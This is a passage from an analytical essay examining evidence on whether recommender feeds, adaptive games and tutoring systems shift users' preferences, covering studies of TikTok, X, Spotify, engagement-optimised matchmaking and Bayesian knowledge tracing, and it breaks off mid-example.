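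Luo, Yao and Zhang attribute this rise to better recommendations within each category, such as games videos that suit a particular viewer. They checked whether the clips might instead have acted as advertisements for celebrities. If so, watch rates should have risen most in the categories closest to celebrity content, and they did not. This is a reasonable argument against a new taste for celebrities, but a weaker one against people becoming keener to watch whatever came next. The researchers reply that viewing of live streams, which a separate system recommends, did not increase. But people can get into the habit of watching short videos without wanting to watch live broadcasts.

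Other details fit discovery poorly. If the app had undersupplied celebrity videos in particular, their share of recommendations should have risen the most. It rose by 1.5 per cent during the campaign and 0.6 per cent over the next eight weeks, while the share of games videos rose by 3.9 per cent in both periods. Luo, Yao and Zhang found the largest changes among users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content, but this pattern is uncertain because the differences between exposure groups were not statistically significant.

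The size of the effect is also puzzling, because the app already recorded each person's reaction to about 400 videos a day, and one more should have added little to its estimate. The clip may have mattered less as evidence about people's interest in celebrities than because it kept them watching. This would have given the app hours of extra late-night viewing to learn from, and games and anime may simply be what people watch at that time. In that case the app did learn, but from behaviour that its own campaign had produced.

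The gradual decline in use could reflect a fading habit or a control group that caught up. The app trains on everyone's data, so it may have applied what it learned to the control group too.

Researchers could help separate these possibilities by using the platform's logs to compare how often the two groups watched the same video at the same time of night, several weeks after the campaign. Equal watch rates would support preference discovery, and higher rates among people in the campaign would point to entrenchment or a preference shift. An equal-menu test of both groups would be better still. Neither test would show whether these viewers approved of being awake. The campaign was meant to get people to go to bed, but the study did not measure effects on sleep or well-being, so the app learned at most a revealed preference for more videos.

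### When people are paid to use less

Earlier work also suggests that habit matters. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song paid a random group of smartphone users to cut down on social media for about three weeks. After the payments stopped, this group still used social media less than the comparison group did. The economists conclude that social media is habit-forming, which means that using it today raises a person's demand for it later. Similarly, in the deactivation experiment, people used Facebook less after four weeks away from it.

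The economists also let some participants set limits on their own future screen time, and the limits substantially reduced use. This is direct evidence that many people use social media more in the moment than they would choose to in advance. The economists fitted a model to these results and estimated that self-control problems account for 31 per cent of social media use, though that figure depends on the model's assumptions.

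Of the four explanations, this is entrenchment, though of the amount of use rather than a taste for particular content. The trial cannot show how much of the entrenchment is due to adaptation. A person who spends less time on a feed also gives it less to learn from, so some of the lasting fall in use could come from a less accurate user model that makes worse recommendations. The sleep-reminder experiment has the same problem in reverse, since more use both strengthens the habit and produces more data.

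### Personalised podcasts

In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020), David Holtz and colleagues ran an experiment on Spotify to test the effect of personalising podcast recommendations. One group received recommendations based on the music they had listened to, while the other was recommended podcasts popular among people of similar demographics.

Personalisation raised the number of podcast streams by 29 per cent. It also made each person's listening 11.5 per cent less diverse on average, and listening across all users 6.0 per cent more diverse. In the simulations by Barlacchi and colleagues, by contrast, individuals' consumption became more varied while collective consumption generally did not. The comparison feed helps to explain the difference, because a list of popular podcasts offers similar people the same mixture. Replacing it with personal lists gives a comedy fan more comedy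 and a history fan more history, so each listener's range narrows and the two have less in common.

Narrowed exposure could account for that result, because the two groups were choosing from different lists. However, Holtz and colleagues also found signs that personalisation affected what people streamed from parts of the app the experiment had not changed. The different lists can't by themselves explain those choices. Listeners may have gone back to shows they had discovered through the list and liked, or acquired a taste for a new kind of show, or Spotify's other recommenders may have adjusted to the additional listening.

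## Platform records, audits and surveys

Most researchers cannot change what a platform shows its users, but they can record what people see and do, run their own accounts, or ask people what they want. Such evidence rarely shows that a feed changed anyone's preferences, because people who see different content usually differed to begin with. It is better at showing whether engagement matches what people say they value, and how a feed responds when a user's behaviour changes.

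### What people reply to on X

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the values people claim with the values their feeds promote. In September and October 2024, the researchers surveyed 715 US users of X about 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring. A browser extension collected each person's "For you" feed and the posts from accounts they followed, and a language model scored the posts for the values they expressed. The researchers then estimated which values made a post from a followed account more likely to appear in the "For you" feed. They left out posts from other accounts, so the results do not simply reflect whom people chose to follow.

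They measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists rank the 19 values identically, 0 when the rankings are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. The values in posts from followed accounts had a moderate positive correlation with users' own values (0.30), but the values the algorithm promoted had a slight negative correlation with them (−0.15). The table shows the second figure by party and includes posts that participants engaged with over the next 24 hours.

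| Correlation with users' stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts the algorithm promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

A second study found much the same pattern, except that the algorithm's figure for Republicans was slightly positive (0.04).

Unlike their likes and reposts, people's replies hardly fit their values. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people often reply in order to argue, and that the algorithm then shows them more posts to argue with. They cite code the company published in 2023, which gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. At that ratio, a 2 per cent chance of a reply raises a post's score as much as a 54 per cent chance of a like. X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, partly confirmed this account in 404 Media's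 *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), saying that the company knew angry replies brought people more of the same content and had recently changed the reply predictor to favour friends' posts.

The evidence that replies cause the mismatch is weaker than the evidence that the mismatch exists. The researchers had 961 usable engagement events from 149 people. If replies made up 6.8 per cent of these, as they did overall, the last row of the table is based on about 65 replies.

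The main estimates of what the algorithm promotes also pool everyone's feeds. In these estimates, the algorithm promoted posts about rules, security and tradition most and demoted posts about caring and dependability most. If most participants ranked caring near the top, as people usually do in such surveys, an algorithm that demoted posts about caring for everybody would produce a negative correlation without learning anything from individual replies. Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that the reply mechanism still needs a causal test.

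If this is right, engagement can rise while preferences stay the same. Someone who replies angrily to a post already on their screen has chosen to reply rather than scroll past, but has not chosen a feed with such posts over one without them. An equal-menu test would therefore need to record what people choose to see, because counting replies would repeat the platform's mistake of treating them as a preference for such posts.

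In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) asked 806 Twitter users in February 2023 whether they wanted to be shown posts like those in their feeds. Each participant saw, in random order, the first ten posts chosen by the algorithm and the ten most recent posts from accounts they followed. Participants did not prefer the political posts that the algorithm had picked, and those posts made them feel worse about their political opponents. These answers are stated preferences, and some people may have been reluctant to admit that they enjoy political conflict, but the question was about posts from their own feeds.

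### Accounts that follow a script

Researchers can also replace the person with an artificial account, or "sock puppet", that follows fixed rules, such as watching every cooking video to the end and skipping everything else. The account has no preferences that could change, so if two accounts with the same history start to behave differently and their feeds then diverge more than chance would explain, the difference comes from the platform's response to that behaviour.

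Kaplan and colleagues audited TikTok's mobile app this way, using cooking, fitness and sports betting as topics. An account first searched for its topic and watched 25 of the results. It then scrolled through 200 videos in its "For You" feed, watching those on the topic and skipping the rest within two seconds. The researchers copied the account's viewing history in that feed onto new accounts by replaying the data the app had sent to TikTok, which let them test different later behavior on accounts with the same history.

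In a first test, cooking made up 30.5 per cent of the next 200 videos shown to account copies that kept watching the topic. The share was 16 per cent for copies that skipped cooking videos and 4.75 per cent for copies that marked them "Not Interested", about the same as for an account that had never shown an interest in cooking. The researchers then ran the full experiment five times for each of three topics. Marking videos "Not Interested" reduced the topic's share more than skipping them did in 10 of the 15 runs, and the researchers found no clear difference in the other five.

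In the last phase, some accounts went back to watching the topic while others kept rejecting it. Kaplan and colleagues call it a relapse if the accounts that went back then received significantly more videos on the topic than those that kept rejecting it.

| Topic | Share of feed after showing interest | Share for an account that skipped everything | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not Interested" |
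|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 44.5% | 8.5% | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 38% | 1.5% | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 44.5% | 1.5% | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Ars Technica's *TikTok users don't have as much agency over their FYPs* (2026) described the algorithm as gradually relapsing unless a user keeps repeating the same feedback. The experiment does not show this, because every account that relapsed had started watching the videos again, and no account simply stopped giving feedback. A feed that responds to renewed watching is useful to someone whose interest in cooking has returned, but it could entrench betting in someone trying to give it up by turning one lapse into many. The experiment used artificial accounts, so it cannot show how often people are trying to give up what they have started watching again.

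Audit accounts behave more simply than people do. Kaplan and colleagues' accounts never liked or shared anything, and they never took up a new interest that could displace the old one. A partial comparison with real use comes from *AutoLike* (2025), which cites an analysis of real users' TikTok data in which 30 to 50 per cent of videos were personalised, with likes and follows having the largest effect.

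Audit results can also go out of date. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier audits after three years and found significant changes. Small differences in the simulated user's interests or actions affected the results too. Records obtained under European privacy law suggested that in some set-ups the recommender may have ignored the accounts' explicit actions altogether. An audit's finding that a button has no effect may therefore apply only to scripted accounts, not to real users.

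Scripted accounts are especially useful when compared with the records of real people. Suppose a scripted account starts with a person's viewing history in January and picks at random from its recommendations. If cooking makes up 80 per cent of what the person watches in June and 60 per cent of what the scripted account watches, the person's own choices account for roughly 20 points. This is only a rough estimate because those choices also influenced the person's later recommendations. The effect of people's own choices can be large. Milli and colleagues note that viewers often reached extreme YouTube channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, according to studies done after many observers had blamed YouTube's recommendations.

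### Barrier-to-Exit

Artificial accounts can test a feed only as it is now, so researchers need old records to find out whether a recommender has become harder to steer over the years. In *Human self-determination within algorithmic sociotechnical systems* (2019), Rakova and Chowdhury proposed Barrier-to-Exit, a measure meant to capture how much effort users must make to signal that their preferences have changed. They demonstrated it on film ratings from MovieLens. In *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (2023), Rystrøm applied it to Amazon book ratings from 1998 to 2018.

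The measure starts with a score for each reader's revealed preference for a category, such as thrillers, in period t:

cₜ = Σ (relevance of the book to the category × the reader's rating)

The sum covers all the books the reader rated in that period. Relevance runs from 0 to 1 and ratings from 1 to 5, so a pure thriller with five stars adds 5 and a half-relevant book with four stars adds 2. The reader's recent scores then set an upper and a lower threshold:

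Xₜ = mean of recent scores + 2 standard deviations

Yₜ = mean of recent scores − 2 standard deviations

A reader counts as having changed preference when the score goes from above the upper threshold to below the lower one. Barrier-to-Exit is the sum of the scores in between:

Barrier-to-Exit = Σ cₜ, for the periods in between where Yₜ < cₜ < Xₜ

In an invented example with the thresholds fixed at 10 and 2 for simplicity, a reader whose scores are 11, 7, 5, 3 and 1 has a barrier of 7 + 5 + 3 = 15. A reader whose scores are 11, 4 and 1 has a barrier of 4.

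Rystrøm began with about 51 million ratings by 15 million people. Just over 50,000 of them had rated enough books, and changed enough, to have a measurable barrier. Rystrøm adjusted for how many books people rated and for differences between readers and between categories, and found that the barrier grew by 1.8 per cent a year, or about 43 per cent over 20 years.

Rystrøm concludes that the study provides no "smoking gun" for manipulation. Amazon's recommender probably learns mostly from browsing and purchases, so ratings are an indirect record of what it responds to. The readers in the sample were unusually active, and the few observations from the early years have a lot of influence over the trend.

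A deeper problem is that the formula doesn't include recommendations. A reader who slowly loses interest in thrillers gets a high barrier even if Amazon neither helped nor hindered the change. The measure also leaves out readers who never left a category, for whom the barrier would be highest, and readers who switched at once, because they have no scores in between.

There is also no comparison group to show how readers' tastes would have changed without recommendations. An earlier MovieLens study that Rystrøm cites shows why this matters. The range of films users were exposed to narrowed slightly over time, but it narrowed less for those who followed the recommendations than for those who did not. Without the second group, the recommender would have looked responsible for the whole decline. The growth on Amazon is therefore weak evidence of entrenchment, though it is a reason to investigate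 further.

### Do heavy users learn to like the algorithm?

In a 2026 survey, 46 per cent of Americans preferred chronological feeds and 26 per cent preferred algorithmic ones. Among the heaviest social media users, 44 per cent preferred algorithmic feeds and 38 per cent preferred chronological ones, according to YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*. Sky TG24's *Feed social* (2026) interpreted these figures as a sign that the most frequent users adapt to the algorithm and even learn to appreciate it.

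That would be a preference shift, and the experiments on mere exposure make it plausible. But it could equally be that people who already like algorithmic feeds spend more time on them. Or heavy users may get better recommendations because they give the system more data. They would then prefer the algorithm because it works better for them, without any change in what they want to see.

Age complicates all three explanations. YouGov surveyed 1,156 adult citizens in January 2025 and found that people under 30 preferred algorithmic feeds to chronological ones by 51 to 30 per cent, while older people preferred chronological feeds by 57 to 16 per cent. Among those under 30, 43 per cent spent at least five hours a day on social media, compared with 13 per cent of older adults.

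As a rough check using these figures, suppose that a fifth of adults are under 30 and that, within each age group, heavy and light users have the same preferences. Under-30s would then make up about 45 per cent of the people who spend five hours a day or more. Among those heavy users, 32 per cent would prefer the algorithm and 45 per cent the chronological feed, compared with 23 and 52 per cent of all adults. The chronological feed's lead would shrink from 29 points to 13, even though heavy use and preference had no effect on each other.

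In the 2026 survey, the lead was 20 points among all adults and −6 among the heaviest users, a difference of 26 points. Age might therefore explain more than half of that difference, but not all of it, if the heaviest users in that survey were a similar group.

Trends over time do not show the direction of causation either. Between March 2023 and January 2025, the share of under-30s who preferred algorithmic feeds rose from 38 to 51 per cent, and the share spending at least five hours a day on social media rose from 32 to 43 per cent. Under either of the first two explanations, these shares would be expected to rise together. Surveying the same people repeatedly would help by showing whether use or preference tends to change first. A stronger test would be to randomly assign people to one kind of feed for several months and then ask which they would choose.

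The wording of the question also affects the results. When an earlier YouGov poll let people rate each option separately, 76 per cent called chronological display a good idea and 48 per cent said the same of algorithmic display. These figures add up to 124 per cent, so at least 24 per cent of people approved of both. Some people who pick the chronological feed when they have to choose one may therefore have no objection to the algorithm. People's stated preference also differs from their behaviour. In the Meta experiment, they spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram when the feed was chronological.

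### Telling the feed what to show

Platforms now let users do more than choose between two feeds. Facebook's October 2026 controls use a language model to interpret what users write, and Trattner reports that recommendations can change within the same session. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed* that Instagram's topic controls, called "Your Algorithm", reached its main feed in June.

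*Bonsai* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from researchers at Princeton that builds feeds for the social network Bluesky from users' stated preferences. A user states in broad terms what the feed is for, selects the sources, edits written instructions about what to include or leave out, and sets the priorities for ranking. The user can revise these preferences at any time.

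Facebook, by contrast, also weighs the user's behaviour. Trattner argues that an explicit request to pause a topic should hold for its stated period even if the person reads a related article. In the TikTok audit, behaviour sometimes overrode an explicit request, as watching the topic again brought it back in 5 of the 15 runs in which an account had pressed "Not Interested".

Few people seem to use such controls. Kaplan and colleagues cite earlier research that found low adoption, partly because the controls are awkward to use. TikTok's "Not Interested" button, for example, is hidden in the share menu or behind a long press. Milli and colleagues add that platforms collect far less data from controls and surveys than from engagement, which makes stated preferences harder to predict. Tools that accept written instructions may take less effort to use, but there is little public data on how many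 people use them.

Researchers have better evidence on what people choose when they are given the controls directly. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), users set weights on the same family of values that Epstein and colleagues studied. In experiments with 141 and 250 people, the resulting feeds matched users' values and differed substantially from feeds ranked by engagement. Young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) also distinguished between news that attracts engagement and news that an ideal feed should prioritise. They judged the balance and diversity of the feed as a whole, which a button on a single post cannot capture.

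When Milli and colleagues re-ranked posts by what users said they wanted, the feed contained less anger and hostility, but possibly more content that users already agreed with. A feed built on stated preferences could therefore narrow the range of views users see, too.

People may also click less on what they ask for. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted with recommendations based on what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to choose the first kind and enjoyed it more, so a company that judged the two systems by clicks alone would pick the first. But after the second kind, people felt their time had been better spent and were more willing to pay for the service and use it again.

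## Games that adapt to the player

Unlike a feed, which picks from videos that other people have made, a game can create what it offers next. It can widen a gap, weaken an enemy or find an easier opponent, usually without notifying the player. Some researchers have trained games' user models on what players report enjoying. Companies more often optimise for continued play, which can lead to different games.

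### Building a level for one player

Procedural content generation means using algorithms to make parts of a game, such as levels, maps or quests. Yannakakis and Togelius, in *Experience-Driven Procedural Content Generation*, describe a version they introduced in 2011, in which a model of the player's experience guides the algorithm. It works as a loop:

1. The game records how a person plays a level.
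2. A model uses this record to predict how enjoyable, challenging or frustrating the person would find other levels.
3. A search program scores the possible levels with the model.
4. The game presents the level with the best score.
5. The game records how the person plays it, updates its estimates and searches again.

The designer has to decide what the score measures and how to describe levels compactly enough to search. A grid that lists every coin and wall separately allows far too many variations to try them all. A short list of properties, such as the number and width of the gaps, makes the search manageable.

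In *Towards Automatic Personalized Content Generation for Platform Games* (2010), Shaker, Yannakakis and Togelius built this loop for a clone of Super Mario Bros, in which the player runs and jumps from one end of a level to the other. They described each level with four numbers: how many gaps it had, how wide they were on average, how they were spread out, and how much of the level ran from right to left.

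To train the model, the researchers had 327 people play pairs of levels and say which was more fun, which was more challenging and which was more frustrating. People could also answer "both" or "neither". Removing these unclear answers left 458 of the 654 pairs for the question about fun.

The model is a small neural network that takes in a level's settings and measurements of how somebody played it, such as time spent running, and gives a fun score. Nobody had told the researchers that a level was worth 0.7, so the network could not learn to reproduce such numbers. It only had to put the levels in the right order:

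if the player preferred level A to level B, then score(A) > score(B)

A network that gives A 0.4 and B 0.6 gets this pair wrong. The researchers used an evolutionary method, which repeatedly alters networks and keeps those that match the most answers. The resulting networks ordered 70 per cent of the pairs correctly for fun, 75 per cent for challenge and 89 per cent for frustration, where guessing would get 50 per cent. The researchers then optimised fun, the least accurately predicted of the three.

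After each level, the program used the record of how the person had just played to predict how much fun they would have with each of about 12,000 possible settings, then built the level with the highest prediction. For four human players, predicted fun averaged between 81 and 94 per cent. These scores came from the same model that had chosen the levels, so they show that the search worked but not whether people enjoyed the levels. Only ten people compared a random level with an adapted one, and six preferred the adapted level. If people had no preference and chose at random, at least six out of ten would choose the adapted level 38 per cent of the time.

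After each level, the program updates its record of how the person plays, but its rule for what is fun comes from other people's answers and never changes. Someone who grew tired of wide gaps but kept playing the same way would still get them.

The score also depends partly on the player's style. When the researchers tested the system with two game-playing programs, predicted fun averaged 81 per cent for the one that moved more like a human and 69 per cent for the other. A system that planned further ahead could therefore raise its score by getting people to play differently, but the Mario system plans only one level ahead.

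Asking people about two levels they have just played avoids some problems of stated preferences, since nobody has to imagine an unfamiliar experience. But *A Methodology for Player Modeling based on Machine Learning* (2013) warns that players may find it hard to distinguish the preferences they would like to have from those they express in the game.

### From enjoyment to staying

Dynamic difficulty adjustment, an older and simpler kind of adaptation, makes a game harder when the player does well and easier when the player does badly. In *The experience-driven perspective*, Shaker, Togelius and Yannakakis give the example of racing games in which rival cars always seem to be just ahead or just behind. Players may lose interest if they are so far ahead that there is no challenge, or so far behind that they have no hope of catching up. The paper also points out that a game can be difficult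 in several ways. One person may find it hard because it needs quick reactions, while another may find the same game hard because it is easy to get lost in.

This reasoning assumes that players keep playing a game if they enjoy it and stop if they don't. That is often true, but not always. Suppose 70 per cent of players find level A more fun than level B. Level A ends so satisfyingly that only 40 per cent go straight on to another level, while B ends with a near miss and 55 per cent go on. A program that learns from players' reports would choose A, while one that learns from continued play would choose B, and each would have adapted successfully by its own measure.

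Companies mostly use the second kind of measure. *Experimentation in Gaming* (Runge, 2025) lists engagement, retention (how many players come back) and monetisation (how much they spend) as the things that experiments help game teams optimise.

Chen, Aghdaie and colleagues (2017), in *EOMM*, applied this to matchmaking, the process that pairs players for online matches. Most matchmaking systems try to pair people of equal skill, on the assumption that players like fair games. The researchers, several of whom worked for the games company Electronic Arts, instead chose the pairs that minimised the total risk of players leaving:

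total risk = Σ [c(i, j) + c(j, i)], summed over all pairs

Here c(i, j) is the probability that player i stops playing for a certain time after being matched with player j. In data from one of the company's games, this risk depended heavily on a player's last three results.

| Last three results, oldest first | Players who then stopped for a week |
|---|---|
| Loss, loss, win | 2.6–2.7% |
| Win, win, win | 3.7% |
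| Win, win, loss | 4.9% |
| Loss, loss, loss | 5.1% |

Suppose Ann has lost her last two matches and Ben has won his last two. If Ann beats Ben, their risks add up to about 7.6 percentage points (2.7 for Ann and 4.9 for Ben). If Ben wins, they add up to 8.8 (5.1 for Ann and 3.7 for Ben). Leaving draws aside, the total averages 8.2 if the match is even and 7.8 if Ann has an 80 per cent chance of winning. The system would therefore tend to match Ann with a weaker opponent who is on a winning streak.

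Chen and colleagues also worked out when fair matches would be best if players' risk of quitting depended only on their next result. If evenly matched players draw more often, fair matches minimise the total risk when a win and a loss together drive away more players than two draws, and maximise it when they drive away fewer. In the game they studied, however, about 20 per cent of matches ended in a draw whatever the difference in skill. Every other match produced one winner and one loser, so the choice of opponent would not change the total risk. Any gain from matchmaking in this game would therefore come from taking players' histories into account.

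The researchers tested the method in a simulation based on 36.9 million real matches. With 500 players waiting, an average of 261.2 were still playing after a round, compared with 259.2 under skill-based matching. The gain was below 1 per cent for every pool of 200 or more players, and with 100 players skill-based matching did slightly better.

The simulation used the same model of risk to choose the pairs and to decide who left, so it could not show whether the model described people accurately. It also drew new players for each round and never followed anyone through a series of arranged wins and losses. Chen and colleagues project that the gain would grow to 15 per cent over 20 rounds, but this assumes that players would keep responding the same way.

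In the simulation, a player counted as lost after eight hours without a match, so someone who loved their last game and then slept for eight hours would count as lost. The company could also switch the system's measure from the risk of leaving to play time or spending and keep the rest of the system, so the measure is easy to change and hard for a player to notice.

An average can also hide opposite effects on different people. Mobile Dev Memo's *Getting ML-Based App Personalization Right* describes a field experiment that placed players who were likely to be active into active groups. The number of rounds played rose by 12 per cent, but the less active groups became even less active.

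### Easier puzzles for people about to leave

The best evidence on difficulty comes from a randomised trial. *Personalized game design for improved user retention and monetization in freemium games* (Ascarza, Netzer and Runge, 2025) studied 12 weeks of records from about 330,000 players of a mobile game similar to Candy Crush Saga, in which players clear a board by matching pieces of the same colour. The game is free, but players can buy coins to get extra help, replace lost lives or pass "gates". A gate appears after every 20 levels from level 40 onwards, and players must either wait five days or pay about a dollar's worth of coins to pass it.

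The trial covered players who had passed level 20 and had played fewer than 20 rounds in the previous week, which the company took as a sign that they might leave. For a random 42 per cent of them, the software made the boards easier by putting more pieces of the same colour together and adding more special pieces. Every night it recalculated the next day's difficulty. The less someone had played in the past week, the easier the boards were, and anyone who reached 20 rounds went back to normal difficulty.

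The table compares the two groups after the first day of the change. The first three rows and the last row describe that day alone.

| Outcome | Normal boards | Easier boards |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds won | 36.8% | 50.9% |
| Rounds played per person | 5.6 | 6.8 |
| New levels passed per person | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Played the next day | 29.5% | 32.2% |
| Played again within 7 days | 64.3% | 66.8% |
| Played again within 14 days | 74.3% | 76.3% |
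| Rounds in which the player used extra help | 2.3% | 2.0% |

Over 30 days, people in the group with easier boards played on about one more day and for ten more rounds, an increase in engagement of roughly 20 per cent. They also spent more money, which surprised the company, because players tend to pay when they are stuck. The easier boards reduced the need for help in each round, but people played more rounds, and those who reached a gate were more likely to pay to get through it.

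Ascarza and colleagues estimate the added revenue at seven or eight cents per player over the 30 days, about four-fifths of it from purchases and the rest from advertising. They used typical prices because they did not have the company's revenue figures. A summary by Columbia Business School misreports these shares of the added revenue as increases of 21 per cent in advertising revenue and as much as 79 per cent in purchases. It also states that the approach makes players enjoy the game more, which may be true, but the trial measured only play and spending.

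The trial shows clearly that easier boards caused people to play more, but not that their preferences changed. Someone who likes winning, and wins half the time instead of a third, has a good reason to play another round without liking the game any more than before. The software had made the game a better option compared with everything else the players could do. Later visits don't show whether preferences changed either, because people who had played little kept getting easier boards.

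The gates allow a fairer comparison, since both groups faced the same wait and the same price. Players with easier boards paid real money in 0.124 per cent of the rounds they played while stopped at a gate, compared with 0.105 per cent for the others. The researchers attribute this difference to progress, which makes people want to go further. But easier boards also changed which players reached the gates, and the two groups were buying slightly different things, because players with easier boards could expect easier levels past the gate. The higher rate could therefore reflect a stronger desire to continue, or an unchanged desire for a better product.

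The trial also found that people who had been stuck on a level for many rounds increased their play more than average when the boards became easier, though their spending did not generally rise any further. Easier boards may have let players who were about to quit in irritation keep doing something they already wanted to do, but they could also be the start of entrenchment for players who were losing interest and would have been happy to stop. The software treated both groups alike because it used only the number of rounds they had played.

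### Who sets the difficulty

Even if easier boards keep people playing, players do not always find the easiest games most motivating. *Is Difficulty Overrated?* (Lomas et al., 2017) reports three experiments on an online educational game, covering more than 20,000 play sessions. The first, with 10,472 sessions, assigned some players to a difficulty at random and let others choose. The easiest games were the most motivating for players who had no choice, while moderately difficult games were the most motivating for those who chose for themselves.

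A program that assigned difficulty and learned from the results would therefore settle on easy games, while one that learned from people's own choices of difficulty might infer that they wanted a challenge. Each would have learned a revealed preference, but from a different kind of choice, because players who were assigned a difficulty could only continue or stop, while the others could pick the level they liked.

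The experiment does not establish that choosing a difficulty makes a challenge more enjoyable. Players were randomly assigned to a group that could choose, but within that group, keenness could have affected both which difficulty they chose and how long they played. Suppose keen players will play ten rounds at any difficulty and casual players will play five. If keen players pick moderate games and casual players pick easy ones, moderate games will look twice as motivating even though difficulty has no effect on how long anyone plays. To separate the effect of choosing from these differences between players, researchers could let everyone choose, then randomly give half of them the difficulty they asked for and the other half a different one.

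Some effects attributed to difficulty may come from other things that vary with it. In their second experiment, Lomas and colleagues varied how much novelty players met, and a moderate amount was the most motivating. In the third, they found that the suspense of a close game also helped. They recommend games that are easy but interesting. A system that can adjust only difficulty could not detect the effects of novelty and suspense.

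In *Designing Engaging Games Using Bayesian Optimization*, Khajah and colleagues (2016) searched for the game settings that kept people playing longest. Bayesian optimisation uses the results so far to decide which settings to try next, so researchers need not test every combination. The result depends on what players are able to do. If they can only choose when to stop, the search finds the game they are slowest to leave, which may not be the one they would pick.

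### When the player changes

Game designers know that a player's tastes can change. They borrow the term concept drift from machine learning, where it means that a pattern a model has learned no longer holds. Roberts and Chen (2013) note in *Learning-Based Procedural Content Generation* that a player's idea of fun may drift over time, and they designed a system for the shooting game Quake to cope with this.

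The system works out which difficulty a player likes from how they play, without having to ask them. It first gives a new player a few test levels to find their favourite difficulty, then generates levels of that difficulty and keeps checking their play for signs that they have stopped enjoying them. If it detects a change, it goes back to the test levels to find the new favourite.

This design detects drift in a player's preferences and follows it, whatever its cause. A player may want harder levels in June because of practice, because a friend has started playing, or because the game has spent months getting the player used to them. If the game's own levels caused the change, following it could push the player further in the same direction, as in the worked example of a feed that amplifies a small lean.

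The data for the Quake system came from 895 surveys that 140 people filled in after playing. One enthusiast filled in 154 of them. The researchers excluded this player's answers as inconsistent because the player had tried the same levels several times and judged them differently. This was a sensible precaution against careless answers, but given the experiments on repeated exposure, we would also expect players to change their minds about a level after playing it repeatedly. The excluded answers were the most promising record of a player's changing taste.

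Roberts and Chen then tested the system on four people, who each played ten levels from it and ten from each of two non-adaptive alternatives. They compared the systems using a score based on how often each player enjoyed levels of a given difficulty. The adaptive system did clearly best for two players and slightly best for a third, but completely random levels scored higher for the fourth. Ten levels also leave little time for a player's taste to change, so the experiment barely tested the part of the system that handles change.

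A model can also drift when no individual has changed. *ConceptExplorer* (2020) examined spending in an online role-playing game and found that the number of players on one server doubled on the day the operators merged it with another. Spending patterns could then shift just because different people were playing. *CognitionNet* (2025) avoids this problem by following individuals on a skill-gaming platform as they move between styles of play. It describes one player whose approach became more practical as she grew confident in her skills. There was no comparison group, so ordinary learning could explain her change as well as the platform could.

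The rewards built into a game can also make players look more alike than they are. *Player-Centered AI for Automatic Game Personalization* (Zhu and Ontañón, 2020) describes Avian, a bird-watching game whose designers wanted to infer each player's style from their actions. Most players seemed to share one style. The designers then realised that the actions associated with that style were the way to win, and that most of the game's content involved them. When the designers added places to explore and an online gallery for sociable players, a more even mix of styles appeared. The first version had narrowed what people did, so a user model trained on it would have attributed behaviour to players' tastes when the game's rules had produced it.

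Zhu and Ontañón go further than most designers and argue that personalisation "also changes the player". One of their examples is a learning game designed to do this, which identified whether someone preferred to explore or to pursue goals, then nudged them to try the opposite. Their general claim is plausible, but they support it with an argument about feedback loops, not with measurements of players before and after.

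### The test that nobody ran

None of these studies let a game adapt to its players for a period and then offered them all the same options. The Mario experiment compared a random level with the first adapted one, before adaptation could have had much effect. Lomas and colleagues let a separate group choose their difficulty, rather than the players whose difficulty the software had been setting. The puzzle-game trial had a large control group and ran for more than seven weeks, but it ended without giving both groups the same options.

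The company could have tested whether the adjustment changed which difficulty players preferred by switching it off at the end of the trial and letting everyone choose between boards of several labelled difficulties. Ascarza and colleagues suggest future research on how players behave after normal difficulty returns, and ask whether easier boards might hold back the development of skill.

Offering both groups the same choices is harder with games than with feeds because players differ in skill. Suppose players from the adaptive group chose easy boards 60 per cent of the time and control players did so 45 per cent of the time. The adaptive group might have come to like easy games, or they might want as much challenge as before but find the same boards harder because they have had less practice at hard ones. Researchers could measure how often each person wins, then offer everyone boards that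 they have, for example, a 30, 50 or 70 per cent chance of winning. If people from the adaptive group still chose the 70 per cent boards more often, a lack of skill could not easily explain the difference.

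## Learning systems that adapt to the student

Schools use tutoring programs to change the pupils who use them. If a pupil couldn't add fractions in January and can in June, the program may have worked. Tutoring companies say how they want users to change, and teachers can check the result with a separate test. Designers of feeds and games rarely state such a goal, which makes teaching a useful contrast. But some learning programs adapt to what students like instead of what they know, and students sometimes prefer the methods that teach them less.

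### Tracing what a student knows

A common user model in tutoring programs is Bayesian knowledge tracing, which *StanBKT* (2026) credits to a 1994 paper by Albert Corbett and John Anderson. It treats a skill as something a student either has or lacks, estimates the probability that the student has it, and revises that estimate after every answer. *Learning meets Assessment* (2018) explains that the estimate determines which problem set or skill the student works on next.

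A student's answer doesn't always show whether they have the skill, because students who have it sometimes slip and students who lack it sometimes guess correctly. The method also assumes that each exercise has some chance of teaching the skill. *BEAGLE* (2026), which describes a system for simulating learners, uses standard values: a 10 per cent chance that the student has the skill at the start, a 5 per cent chance of a slip, a 20 per cent chance of a lucky guess, and a 25 per cent chance of learning the skill from one exercise.

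Suppose a pupil gets the first fraction problem right. The program compares the probability of a right answer from someone who has the skill with the total probability of a right answer:

revised estimate = (0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.20) = 0.35

It then adds the chance that the pupil has just learned the skill:

new estimate = 0.35 + (0.65 × 0.25) = 0.51

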